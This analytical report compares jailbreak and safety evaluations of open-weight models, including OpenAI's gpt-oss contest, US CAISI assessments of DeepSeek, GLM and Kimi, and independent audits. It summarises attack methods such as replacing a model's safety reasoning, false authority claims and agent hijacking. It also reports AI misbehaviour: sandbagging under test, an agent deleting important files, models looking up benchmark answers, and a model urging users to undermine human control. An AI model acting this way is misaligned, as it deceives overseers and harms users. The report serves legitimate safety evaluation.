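Durner's commended entry also covered "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model hides abilities or deliberately does badly when it appears to suspect a test. Test results are a poor guide to how such a model behaves in normal use. The judges praised this work, but Durner found that results varied widely between hosting companies and between runs of the same experiment, and considered it hard to reach definite conclusions about gpt-oss. An apparent response to being tested could easily be random variation unless the researcher repeats the experiment many times.

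Other entries tested the model as an agent, giving it tools and a task with several steps. Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025), who won with *Mind the Gap*, built a sales assistant from six agents and divided a sample session into 29 steps where an attacker might insert a message. They first attacked the model by itself and succeeded on 15 of 38 harmful requests that it had refused when asked plainly.

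The team then inserted the 15 successful prompts into the agent's session. When the prompts appeared to come from the user, they worked 57% of the time on average, though the success rate varied greatly between steps. They were therefore less reliable against the agent than against the model alone. But attacks adapted to the agent's situation succeeded on some requests that had failed against the model alone. Holistic AI said in its announcement that agents are more vulnerable than models tested in isolation, but the paper's results are more mixed.

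Lin and colleagues found that an agent could do damage even when its user meant no harm. When told to delete a certain percentage of files but keep the important ones, it often deleted important files to reach the target. Across three versions of the task, with ten runs each, it behaved dangerously about 70% of the time. The problem disappeared when the instruction said "most" instead of giving a number. This fault is serious, but it isn't a jailbreak, because the user wasn't trying to get around a refusal.

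The team also split destructive tasks into steps that each looked harmless. The agent completed one such task in eight of ten runs and another in seven of ten. With so few runs, the true rate for the first could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to over 90%.

### Tests on Chinese models

Most papers that came from the contest contain little about how gpt-oss compares with Chinese models. Lin et al. and Wicaksono et al. tested only gpt-oss-20b. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (2025), which cites the contest, is a case study of the same model in Hausa, a West African language.

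Ye and colleagues attacked only OpenAI models, but examined the internal workings of four open-weight models: both gpt-oss models, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B. They trained a simple classifier to estimate which speaker each model associated with a piece of text. All four models associated text written like a user's message mainly with the user, even when it was labelled as tool output. Qwen therefore seems to confuse speakers in the same way as the gpt-oss models, but the team did not measure how often an attack could exploit this.

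*Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025), by a Munich team, provides the most direct comparison. It introduces attacks that skip the model's safety reasoning, replace it with the attacker's own, or make a harmful request look harmless, and reports success rates above 90% against gpt-oss. One of the four methods used to measure success checks only for stock refusal phrases, so the paper's harm scores are more informative. These range from 0 for a refusal or harmless answer to 100 for a highly specific and harmful one.

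The table gives average harm scores on HarmBench. The DeepSeek model is a small Llama model trained on R1's output.

| Type of attack | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 4B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack: request presented as a policy | 11.8 | 33.0 | 37.9 |
| Earlier attack: invented reasoning | 11.7 | 32.1 | 34.5 |
| Earlier attack: repeated rewriting | 34.2 | 30.6 | 37.8 |
| Team's attack: skip the safety reasoning | 41.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 |
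| Team's attack: make the request look harmless | 52.0 | 27.8 | 33.1 |
| Team's attack: replace the reasoning | 65.2 | 42.0 | 42.6 |

gpt-oss-20b was much safer than the other models against two of the three earlier attacks, but it gave more harmful answers than the others did against all three of the team's own attacks. As in the Murcia and IBM team's tests, OpenAI's training seems to have worked best against familiar attacks.

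The reversal doesn't prove that gpt-oss is weaker overall. Chen and colleagues concentrated on gpt-oss, so their attacks may have suited it best. Its larger size may also have helped it give more detailed answers, which raise the harm score. The scores for the team's attacks on gpt-oss came from a hosted copy. The DeepSeek model may have inherited some of its refusals from Meta. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 4, 23 and 45 against the same three attacks, much closer to the Chinese models than to gpt-oss, so the scores don't divide neatly by country.

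### What an open contest can establish

A reproducible entry is good evidence that a weakness exists, because one working example disproves a claim that a model always refuses a certain kind of request. Six hundred teams will also try ideas that a small laboratory would miss. Access to the weights helped too, because Ye and colleagues could not have studied how the model identifies speakers if they had seen only its answers.

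The contest can't provide an attack success rate, because nobody recorded all the failed attempts. Teams submitted their best findings, and each chose its own requests, settings and definition of success. For example, the 39% rate from Wicaksono and colleagues leaves out 12 requests that the model did not refuse even when asked plainly. Counting those as successful attacks would give 27 out of 50, or 54%, though some of the 12 answers may have been harmless. The team also set the model to reason only briefly, which may have weakened its refusals.

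The same type of attack can produce very different success rates. The University of Chicago team's automated attack, with retries, succeeded about 85% of the time. Lin and colleagues tried to recreate it from a public description, without the original code, and succeeded only 3.3% of the time on 30 requests. Their version may have differed from the original in important ways.

Contest judges can also miss errors. Durner later corrected a chart in the commended entry because a mistake in the baseline had reversed the direction of one result. The judges had about two weeks to assess more than 600 entries, so they could hardly have checked every experiment thoroughly.

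The emphasis on novelty creates another gap, because a well-known jailbreak that worked on every request would have scored zero for novelty. Its absence from the winning entries therefore doesn't show how well it works. The wording of the rules may also have influenced what teams looked for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 automated attacks on five open models and changed only the attacker's instructions. More attacks succeeded when the instructions included examples, and fewer did when they defined harm explicitly. People may respond differently from an automated attacker, but teams asked to look for deception and sabotage will probably find more of both.

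A contest with fixed tasks can answer narrower questions. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports on a contest that drew more than 600,000 prompts, mostly for a set of ten challenges. Nobody solved the one that allowed only emojis. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first vetted entrant who could get GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions with a single jailbreak. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for five biology questions. Fixed tasks make it clear whether anyone succeeded, and organisers could set the same ones for an American and a Chinese model.

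OpenAI could reasonably object that inviting attacks makes its model look worse than rivals that fewer people have tested. It isn't clear whether DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai has run a comparable contest. Even if one has, comparing models by their number of published weaknesses would be unfair, because that number depends on how many people looked and what they could win. The objection is weaker when researchers run the same attack on several models, as Chen and colleagues did, but an attack developed on gpt-oss may still put that model at a disadvantage.

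### Did OpenAI outsource its safety work?

The timing is the strongest reason to think so. OpenAI opened the contest after releasing the weights, too late to fix any weakness entrants found. The rules also let teams keep their findings private only until the deadline, so OpenAI was paying people to publish working attacks. It could have run at least part of the contest before the release, on a hosted version.

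The contest was also cheap for OpenAI. The prize fund came to roughly $830 per entry, and about 590 teams won no money.

In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) welcomed the contest but questioned who decides which risks matter. She argued that the search for new vulnerabilities could distract from known problems, including misinformation and worse performance in some languages. She also wanted OpenAI to explain how it would act on the findings, because otherwise, she wrote, outsiders could not tell whether the exercise was real safety work or "accountability theater".

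Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported that before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to estimate the worst an attacker could do with the model. According to OpenAI's Eric Wallace, even these versions did worse than the company's closed o3 model. If that estimate was right, publishing new jailbreaks carried limited risk, which the research benefit could justify. Without a contest, attackers could still have looked for the same weaknesses, and might have kept them secret.

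That defence would be stronger if OpenAI had shown what it did with the results. There is no sign that it released a corrected version of gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI later published gpt-oss-safeguard, two separate models for safety reasoning, but nothing links them to the contest.

OpenAI worked on a similar weakness in its closed models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an automated attacker and used it to make GPT-5.6, but not gpt-oss, more robust. One of its attacks imitated the target's reasoning and cited an invented policy, much as Ye and Cui's entry had done. The contest may have influenced this work, but the automated attacker could also have found the method by itself.

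## The US government's tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi

The US government published jailbreak results five weeks after OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss-20b closed. With a common jailbreaking technique, the most resistant of three DeepSeek models answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while American models answered 8%. But three of the four American models in the evaluation were closed. When the same agency tested another Chinese model in July 2026, it compared that model without filters to American products with their filters switched on.

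The agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Commerce Department. It began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it, but it kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and to assess security vulnerabilities and foreign influence that might come with using them.

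Of five evaluations of Chinese models that CAISI published between September 2025 and July 2026, only two measured how often the models refused harmful requests.

| Published | Chinese model | Refusals measured? | American models in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | yes | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | no | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 |
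| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | no | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | yes | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | no rates reported | leading closed models |

### DeepSeek R1-0528 and the missing score for gpt-oss

The September 2025 evaluation covered 19 benchmarks, most of which measured ability. In the jailbreak test, R1-0528, an update of R1 that CAISI described as DeepSeek's most secure model, complied 94% of the time, so the other two DeepSeek models presumably complied more often.

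CAISI used public jailbreaks, which developers can train against, so its result is more damaging for DeepSeek than Cisco's January result, in which an automated attack jailbroke R1 on every request.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than leading American models to be hijacked when used as an agent. In a hijacking, a third party hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. The 12-fold difference matters to a company that wants to deploy DeepSeek, but it doesn't measure how easily users can jailbreak the model, because in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

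The most important number for comparing open models is the jailbreak rate for gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the evaluation. CAISI did not give that number in its announcement, or say which of the four American models it tested for jailbreaks.

The published average still puts an upper limit on gpt-oss's compliance rate. If the 8% is a simple average of all four American models, their rates add up to 32%, so gpt-oss can't have complied with more than 32% of requests. If CAISI averaged fewer models, the limit is lower. So if gpt-oss was included in the average, its compliance rate was at least 62 percentage points lower than R1-0528's.

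Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives narrower ranges for public jailbreaks, with the American models complying in 5% to 12% of cases and the DeepSeek models in 95% to 100%. CAISI's 94% is just below the DeepSeek range, so the two sets of figures may measure slightly different things. But a rate of 12% or less for gpt-oss would fit the later test by the Murcia and IBM researchers, in which known human-written jailbreaks worked on 8% of requests to gpt-oss-120b.

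Lack of ability is unlikely to explain gpt-oss's low compliance rate. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking lists older results on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Gpt-oss scored 49.5%, DeepSeek V3.1 40% and R1-0528 35.5%. Since gpt-oss outscored both DeepSeek models, it could probably have given useful answers if it had not refused.

The closed models' scores are harder to interpret because filters may have contributed to them. The developers of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 have never published the weights, so Ticong's statement that CAISI ran the models from local copies can't be true of those two. CAISI didn't mention in its announcement whether filters were active. A filter would have to stop about 91% of harmful answers to explain the whole gap between 94% and 8%. That rate is high but not absurd, since Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught 89% in an earlier test. A separate score for gpt-oss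 would be useful because a copy running on CAISI's own machines would have had no such filter.

The test is therefore fairly good evidence that gpt-oss resisted common jailbreaks much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models did. It is poor evidence about American open models in general, because CAISI didn't include any Llama or Gemma models, and gpt-oss is unusually cautious even among American ones.

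### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment three weeks later and published it on 17 July. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. Weak refusals would therefore matter more than they had for R1.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a private set of 30 malicious cyber requests, each a single message. They covered activities such as planning attacks, sabotage and getting around common defences. Attackers and defenders do much of the same work, so CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose.

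CAISI first sent each request without a jailbreak. It then tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported each model's results with the one that worked best on that model. Automated judges decided whether each answer fully complied. CAISI also counted the details in each answer that were relevant to the request.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, both plain and jailbroken. The best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese models it had evaluated, and described it as "moderately robust" to public jailbreaks.

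Choosing the best jailbreak for each model is fairer than using the same one for all, since a prompt that works on DeepSeek may fail on GLM. But this method still understates what a persistent attacker could do. If one jailbreak works on six of the 30 requests and another works on six different ones, CAISI's method gives 20%, but an attacker who tries both gets answers to 12 requests, or 40%. With only 30 requests, a measured rate of 20% would also have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

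GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when CAISI gave it hacking work without an openly malicious purpose, and never refused. CAISI used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark in which a model must develop a way to exploit a flaw in a version of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each task allowed up to 300 turns, and CAISI measured how far a model got before it refused or a safeguard blocked it.

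GLM-5.2's refusals therefore seem to depend heavily on whether the user admits to bad intentions. The model may have been right to comply, because security researchers also develop exploits to prove that a flaw is dangerous. But a criminal can avoid a refusal without a jailbreak by leaving out the malicious purpose.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in greater detail than the American ones. CAISI measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so some of the detailed answers may have been wrong.

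GLM-5.2 also did better in CAISI's agent-hijacking tests than DeepSeek had. None of the 31 public attacks hijacked it. In a separate test, an automated system kept developing new attacks against each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones.

These results suggest that not all Chinese developers neglect refusals. R1-0528 had answered nearly every request when jailbroken, while GLM-5.2 refused most cyber requests even under the most effective of 30 jailbreaks. The two tests used different requests, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The improvement also doesn't extend to every Chinese developer. *Security Stress Test*, by a non-government group, found that a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model still worked unchanged on V4 Pro.

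### Filters on the American side only

The American models in the GLM-5.2 comparison were all closed. CAISI tested their refusals through cloud services with the system-level safeguards that the public would encounter, including any filters the developers had set up for subjects such as biology. But it downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them on its own servers without adding filters.

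CAISI says it wanted to test each model the way people would actually use it. That is the right choice for a government that wants to know where a would-be attacker can get help, and GLM-5.2 clearly does less to stop an attacker than Claude Opus 4.8. But the comparison can't show whether Anthropic trained stronger refusals than Z.ai, because only Claude had filters.

CAISI's capability tests suggest that the filters accounted for much of the American models' resistance. For those tests, CAISI obtained versions of the American models with system-level safeguards disabled but refusal training intact, then ran ExploitBench again to measure their skill.

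| Model | System-level safeguards | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | off | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | off | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | off | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | none | 21.4% |

The score is the share of possible steps towards a working exploit that a model completed, so a model that refused everything would have scored zero. With their filters off, all three American models scored higher than GLM-5.2. CAISI reported no refusal counts for this version of the test, so the American models may have refused some tasks, but their refusal training evidently did not stop them from developing exploits. GLM-5.2's failure to refuse the ten exploit tasks is therefore weak evidence that its training is worse than theirs.

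CAISI had unfiltered versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and could have sent them the same 30 malicious requests, jailbreaks and biology questions that it sent to GLM-5.2, to compare the refusals trained into each model. It could also have tested gpt-oss or a Gemma model, to compare open models from both countries.

CAISI ran all three Chinese models in the same way, so the comparison among them doesn't have this problem. It supports the conclusion that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K2.6.

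Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attributes the weakness to open release, without reference to nationality. Its Frontier AI Trends Report says that safeguards hardly impeded UK AISI's evaluations of recent open-weight models, and that developers generally have fewer safeguards available when they release a model openly.

### Kimi K3

CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot released its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

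The tests included The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and included a deliberately planted way in, so a real network would usually be harder to attack.

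This is a serious finding about a model that anyone can now download, but it doesn't show that K3 refuses less than American models. The institutes set out to measure ability and reported no refusal rates for any model. They did not describe sending openly malicious requests or trying jailbreaks, so K3 might refuse a request with a stated criminal purpose, as GLM-5.2 usually did.

The institutes had also disabled the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to reduce refusals. Those models went further than K3 in the network attack. On ExploitBench, they gained full control of the target on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 never did. Whatever safeguards remained on the American models did not prevent offensive work in these tests, so the institutes' description of K3 would also apply to them.

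The institutes could use only some of their tests on K3 because of how it was being run before its release. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models.

The newspaper article *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported an overall score of 32.2% for K3, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models. This was a poor result for Moonshot as a measure of ability, but a lower score is reassuring for someone worried about misuse.

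### CAISI's impartiality

When CAISI published the DeepSeek results in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said American AI "dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI was more careful in its report than Lutnick, who heads its department and claimed that American AI was generally superior. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes the report's disclaimers, which describe the results as preliminary and acknowledge that the measurements have methodological limitations. CAISI also wrote that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model".

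Hartford called the evaluation a political "hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford makes uncensored models, so has a stake in the argument, but some of the objections are sound. CAISI built some of its benchmarks privately, so outsiders can't repeat those tests. It also left out Llama and Mistral, and testing them might have shown that open models in general are easy to jailbreak. Cisco's results from earlier that year support this, since Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly as R1.

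Other parts of the criticism are weaker. Hartford argued that DeepSeek's weights contain no spyware or backdoors, but CAISI hadn't alleged any in its announcement. CAISI did include one American open model, gpt-oss. Hartford dismissed its larger version as "hilariously easy to jailbreak", which is true with adaptive attacks but not with the ready-made ones CAISI used. Hartford also accepted the main finding, that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-trained American ones. He attributed this to lower spending on safety, which may well be the cause but doesn't make the models any harder to misuse.

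Private benchmarks also have the advantage that developers can't train a model on their questions. In CAISI's (2026) evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but closer to an eight-month-old one on CAISI's own selection, which included unpublished tests. CAISI had committed to that selection in advance, so it could not have picked the benchmarks on which DeepSeek did worst. The commitment covered tests of ability, though, and the evaluation included no jailbreak test.

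CAISI has also published results unfavorable to American companies or favorable to Chinese ones, which an agency that simply wanted to make Chinese AI look bad would probably have left out. In a study of cheating on tests, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 had looked up solutions to Cybench challenges online, but found no such cases for DeepSeek's models or Alibaba's QwQ. It reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, although it had found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's earlier models cost more to use than comparable American ones. It also judged GLM-5.2, made by a Chinese company, to be the best open-weight model of the time.

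The centre has the expertise and access to do better comparisons than most outsiders can. Its technical staff are widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. American developers often give it models with reduced or removed safeguards (CAISI, 2026). That access is voluntary, which might make the centre reluctant to publish results that embarrass the companies, though its report on cheating suggests that it sometimes publishes them anyway.

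Politics seems more likely to have affected which comparisons CAISI made than the numbers it recorded. CAISI published evaluations of Chinese models, as the action plan required, but it has published no equally detailed account of how Llama, Gemma or gpt-oss respond to the same jailbreaks. Even accurate figures can mislead readers if the agency publishes them for only one country's open models.

The administration's control over the centre has also grown. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months after taking over, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order, according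 to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

Senator Ted Budd objected in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), asking the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible because open findings help other researchers. He defended CAISI's expertise, but he valued it partly for steering customers away from Chinese models, and praised it for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

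The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July despite the reported pause. Their summaries contain no quotations from politicians and no mention of adversaries. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI states plainly which models had filters. Readers can find the mismatch only because of this disclosure, which is a strong reason to take CAISI's measurements seriously.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, and gave the agency's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Meta and Reflection had released Muse Spark Open and Beam only weeks earlier, and CAISI seems not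 to have published a test of either. The centre already has the 30 cyber requests and 30 jailbreaks it used on GLM-5.2, and could run them on both American models without filters.

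## Newer Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models

By the time CAISI tested GLM-5.2, newer versions had replaced most of the Chinese models that did badly in 2025. Academic and non-profit groups have tested several of them, and the results don't support a general American lead. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than any leading American open model in a large comparison from Qatar. But simple attacks on DeepSeek's V4 Pro worked almost every time.

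### Qwen3.5 against gpt-oss, Gemma and Llama

The Qatar Computing Research Institute published *aiXamine* in August 2026. Jailbreak robustness is one of nine areas it covers, and the institute measured it with three kinds of attack, all dating from 2023:

- Ready-made manipulations, such as role-play, wrap a harmful request in instructions that pull against the model's safety training, or put it in a form that the training probably missed.
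- Coded requests hide the harmful words in a cipher or another encoding, to find out whether the model refuses only what it recognises in plain text.
- In the adaptive attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that each model resisted, so higher is safer. The overall score is the average of the other three.

| Model | Developer | Ready-made | Coded | Adaptive | Overall |
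|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Alibaba (China) | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Alibaba (China) | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98 | 99.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 99.8 | 88.0 | 88 | 91.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI (US) | 99.6 | 91.4 | 72 | 87.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google (US) | 98.3 | 75.4 | 47 | 73.6 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft (US) | 96.4 | 63.9 | 10 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek (China) | 83.1 | 61.1 | 11 | 51.8 |
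| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta (US) | 78.7 | 62.7 | 2 | 47.8 |

The ready-made attacks succeed at nearly the same rate against each of the top five models. The adaptive attack's success rate varies much more, from 1% against Qwen3.5 27B to 12% against gpt-oss-120b, 53% against Gemma 4 and 98% against Llama 3.3. Nearly all the adaptive scores are whole numbers, so the institute probably used about 100 requests. With that sample size, the 11-point difference between Qwen3.5 27B and gpt-oss-120b has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

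Other Llama and Gemma models did no better than Gemma 4 31B. Llama 4 Scout scored 56.4 overall, Gemma 2 27B scored 67.0 and Gemma 3 27B scored 48.0. The one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had the best Llama score, 67.6, perhaps because it failed to follow many of the attacks.

The comparison of Gemma 4 31B with Qwen3.5 27B is especially useful because the two are close in size and both came out in 2026. Other tests of Gemma 4 don't include such a close match. Qwen was 26 points ahead overall and 52 points ahead under the adaptive attack.

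The institute ran the Qwen, gpt-oss, Gemma and Llama models on its own machines, without a hosting company's filters, so filters can't explain Qwen's lead. It accessed DeepSeek R1-0528 through OpenRouter and left the provider's filters on, which could only have raised that model's score.

Qwen3.5 27B resisted more attacks than OpenAI's gpt-oss models and also refused fewer harmless requests, so extra caution doesn't explain its lead over them either. It answered 43% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 15% for gpt-oss-120b and 23% for gpt-oss-20b. It was still much more cautious than Gemma 4, which answered 61%, or Llama 3.3, which answered 95%.

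Qwen3.5 may be less robust than these scores suggest. The institute limited each response to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. A model that reasons at length can reach that limit before answering, and a judge might count the unfinished text as safe. The institute doesn't report the number of such cases. The scores also jump oddly with size, from 62.8 for the two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to 98.6 for the four-billion-parameter one. The jump could be due to better refusals or to a difference in how the larger models use their tokens.

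The larger Qwen3.5 models also did badly on two other safety tests, one on moderation and one on toxic language. Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 and 31, while gpt-oss-120b scored 98 and 92. The institute suggests that Qwen's safety training covers some kinds of harm much better than others.

The choice of judge is a smaller concern. The institute used gpt-oss-120b by default, so OpenAI's model probably graded its own answers. But when the institute rescored everything with Gemma 3 27B, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.985. Any bias toward its own answers would also have helped gpt-oss, which still finished behind Qwen.

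Qwen3.5 scored 99 against the adaptive attack, but it might not resist other attacks as well. Across all the models, the institute found an average gap of 47 points between the type of jailbreak a model resisted best and the type it resisted worst. The adaptive attack was also fairly weak. It succeeded on 12% of requests to gpt-oss-120b, whereas the Murcia and IBM team's attack eventually succeeded on 90%.

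Even so, Alibaba's models seem to have improved a great deal. Known jailbreaks had worked on every request to Qwen3 8B in the Murcia and IBM team's tests, and 86% of Cisco's multi-turn attacks had worked on Qwen3 32B. The tests differ too much to measure the improvement, and the results for Qwen3.5 may not hold for later releases such as Qwen3.8.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the public jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine report that the model refused all their dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism when they asked directly. They then tried three attacks.

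| Type of attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak, reused unchanged | 100% | 15 minutes | the user's message |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | the user's message and the system message |
| False safety verdict placed in the model's answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes | both messages and the start of the answer |

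Each attack succeeded at least 98% of the time in every subject area. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

The public jailbreak is the most damaging result for DeepSeek. Somebody had written it for an earlier model, V3.2, and shared it on social media, so DeepSeek could have found it and trained V4 Pro to resist it. The other two attacks need more control than an ordinary chatbot user has, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy has that control.

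FAR.AI attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official service, so the attacks also got past any filters there. The result is therefore stronger evidence of weakness than a test of the weights alone would have been.

FAR.AI tested no American open model alongside V4 Pro, so its results don't show how the two countries' models compare. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are vulnerable to a related trick, the invented rules that Ye and colleagues used. Testing an American model with the public jailbreak might have shown a clearer difference between the countries, since gpt-oss-120b resisted most known jailbreaks in the Murcia and IBM team's test. But that comparison would have somewhat favoured the American model, because the jailbreak's creator developed it on a DeepSeek model.

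In the MLCommons benchmark by Maple and colleagues, by contrast, V4 Pro became safer under attack. The two findings are compatible because the benchmark averages the results of 11 attacks. If one attack worked every time and the other ten never did, the average success rate would be only 9%, even though a real attacker would use the one that worked.

The benchmark's judge was also error-prone. When Maple and colleagues checked it against human labels, it had wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers and missed 16.4% of the harmful ones. It must have been more accurate on most of the answers people didn't check, because at those error rates even a perfectly safe model would appear to give unsafe answers 37.9% of the time, about twice the average the benchmark recorded under attack. But if the judge's accuracy differed between plain and disguised requests, that alone could create or hide a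 change of a few points.

### Kimi K2.6 and K3

Kimi K2.6 and Google's Gemma 4 31B also became safer under attack in the MLCommons benchmark, so the changes among the benchmark's larger models don't divide by country.

The cloud company Ubicloud compared Kimi K2.6 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a closed Claude model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a newer American open model. Kimi and Nemotron came within 1.4 points of Claude on an average of five safety scores. Nemotron averaged 93.6 and DeepSeek 78.9. Three of the four models, apparently all but DeepSeek, refused at least 96% of HarmBench requests and resisted every jailbreak that Ubicloud took from JailbreakBench.

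This is weak evidence because it comes from a vendor's blog and Ubicloud reused old prompts that no attacker had adapted to the new models. But it is one of the few comparisons to include a recent American open model, which resisted jailbreaks about as well as Kimi and much better than DeepSeek.

Kimi K3 has had a more detailed audit. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), conducted for the group Anzen Research, tested the model in two setups. The first used Moonshot's own service, with step-by-step reasoning on and the company's filter active. The second used the official weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no such filter.

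The filter made K3 appear much more cautious. Through Moonshot's service, K3 seemed to refuse 70% of a set of harmless prompts and 98% of the harmful ones. The unfiltered weights refused 4% and 86.5%, respectively. Most of the apparent refusals of harmless prompts were empty replies, which suggests that the filter had blocked them. Testing K3 only through Moonshot's service would therefore make the downloadable model look safer and far more prone to over-refusal than it is.

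The exact figures are less certain than that broad pattern. Agarwal's results section and his list of test runs give different refusal rates for the unfiltered model. He also changed the reasoning setting together with the filter, so the filter, the lack of reasoning or both could have caused the differences that empty replies can't explain. For example, K3 tried to persuade users to undermine human control of AI in 7% of cases in the first set-up and 95% in the second.

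For jailbreak robustness, Agarwal used StrongREJECT, on which lower scores are safer.

| Model | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.032 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.048 |
| GPT-4o | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.203 |

These scores probably measure how often models refuse direct harmful requests, not how well they resist jailbreaks. The K3 run contained 313 prompts, and StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden questions before any jailbreak is added. *Silent Alarm* (2026), a study of how models recognise danger, uses the same 313 questions as its set of plainly forbidden requests. If Agarwal added no attacks, that would explain how V4 Pro got the best score in August even though FAR.AI had jailbroken it almost every time in May.

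Claude scored by far the worst of the four, which is another reason for caution because Claude models have done well in most other refusal tests. Agarwal also reports only one StrongREJECT score for K3 and doesn't say whether the filter was on. The audit is therefore more useful for showing what a provider's filter can do than for ranking models.

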